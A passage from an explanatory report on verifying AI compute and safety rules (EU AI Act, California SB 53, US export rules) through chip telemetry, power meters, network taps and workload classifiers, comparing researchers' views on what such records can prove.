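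Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden site just below that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days, or a run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

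### Rules that hardware records cannot reach

Many rules concern what a model learned or what people do with it. The AI Act, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Training a model on medical papers could produce almost the same power readings as training it on novels. To check the summary, an auditor needs either the training data or hashes of it together with a re-run of part of the training.

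Safety testing presents a similar problem. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that, before developers deploy a model widely, they must test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. If a developer falsely claimed to have spent two weeks testing a model on 500 chips, telemetry could expose the claim by showing that those chips were idle. But busy chips would not show that the developer chose good tests or reported the results honestly. To check that, an auditor would have to identify the model and run the tests on it.

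Rules about what a model is used for are even harder to verify, because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or for an army with the same pattern of computation. Baker and colleagues also note that a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to achieve its goal. For example, a developer could prove that a training run stayed below a limit on operations, but the resulting model could still be unsafe.

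The table brings these rules together.

| Rule | Fact to be proved | Usable record | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | Total computation that went into one model | Job records and power for chips and time (strong); counters for the speed achieved (moderate) | Synthetic data, and which runs belong to which model |
| California SB 53, 10^26 operations | The same, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The same | Runs that took place months apart or at several providers |
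| US remote-access rule, 12 million TPP | Chips available to restricted companies | Job and billing records (strong for the number of chips) | Ownership of the customer and the company it works for |
| US licences by destination | Location and recipient of each chip | Signed identity and location checks (moderate) | Chips without the software, and resale on paper |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Whether the developer meets the audit's criteria | Telemetry for the completeness of its list of runs (moderate) | Quality of its safety work |
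| White House accord | Whether controls and monitoring work | Random windows compared with the list of monitored runs (moderate) | Whether monitoring would notice dangerous behaviour; no legal enforcement |
| Possible international limit on training | No forbidden run on any chip | Random windows, external meters and re-execution (strong only if the records are genuine) | Hidden chips and disguised training |
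| Rules on training data | What the developer trained on | Committed data and partial re-runs; telemetry alone is very weak | Access to confidential data |
| Rules on safety testing | Which tests the developer ran, and the results | Job records can contradict a claim but can't confirm it | The tests have to be repeated on the right model |
| Rules on purpose | Who used the model, and for what | Almost none from hardware | Contracts, user records and human sources |

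### How much weight classification can bear

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor should rely on classifying workloads. Baker and colleagues give it a small role. They propose six layers of verification and believe each could eventually provide separate, meaningful evidence of compliance.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Shows the most about what the chip did | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
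| Network taps | Could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chip |
| Sensors outside the chip, such as power meters | Could be added to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
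| National intelligence | One state may be able to do it alone | Hard for others to verify |

Sampled records could contribute to the first three layers, but Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a coarse supplement. They want to verify rules on models, data and code, so the auditor must identify exactly which ones the operator used, and a label such as "training" doesn't provide that information. In their sensor layer, the auditor re-runs declared work and uses power readings to check that this work accounts for the total computation.

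A cluster can hide a lot of work without contradicting its energy total (see the compute bound β), so power sensors might be more useful for identifying the type of work than for measuring its amount.

Cankaya objects more broadly that figures such as the total number of training operations, or the share of time a cluster spends on training, are little help in checking whether a state is following rules on particular models and their uses. Cankaya prefers committed records from network taps, partly because the auditor could examine them again later with better software. An operator that wanted to cheat would have to anticipate what that software might detect.

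This objection is hard to answer for rules on how a company tests or uses its models. It is less convincing for compute thresholds, where the legal test is the total amount of compute used. A classifier could also help Cankaya's own design by showing what chips were doing when the committed records list no work for them.

Rahman and Tajdari, the most optimistic, consider their classifier workable as long as the hardware protects the readings, because it detected most disguises and performed best on jobs that used several chips, as any very large run must. Their argument is strongest for cloud customers, because the protection needed against an operator that owns its chips doesn't exist yet. Even with genuine readings, the classifier might still not be reliable enough, because it performed poorly against the hardest disguises and hasn't been tested on large commercial clusters.

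Classification works best on cloud customers, but current law makes little use of it there. The US remote-access rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it has, and the type of work matters only for the recommendation exception. The type of work would matter much more under an international limit on training, where the suspect might be a state that controls the machines, the building and the technicians. An auditor could still use a classifier to choose which windows to investigate first, but another state would be unwise to accept its labels as proof of compliance without its own meters and re-execution of the declared work.
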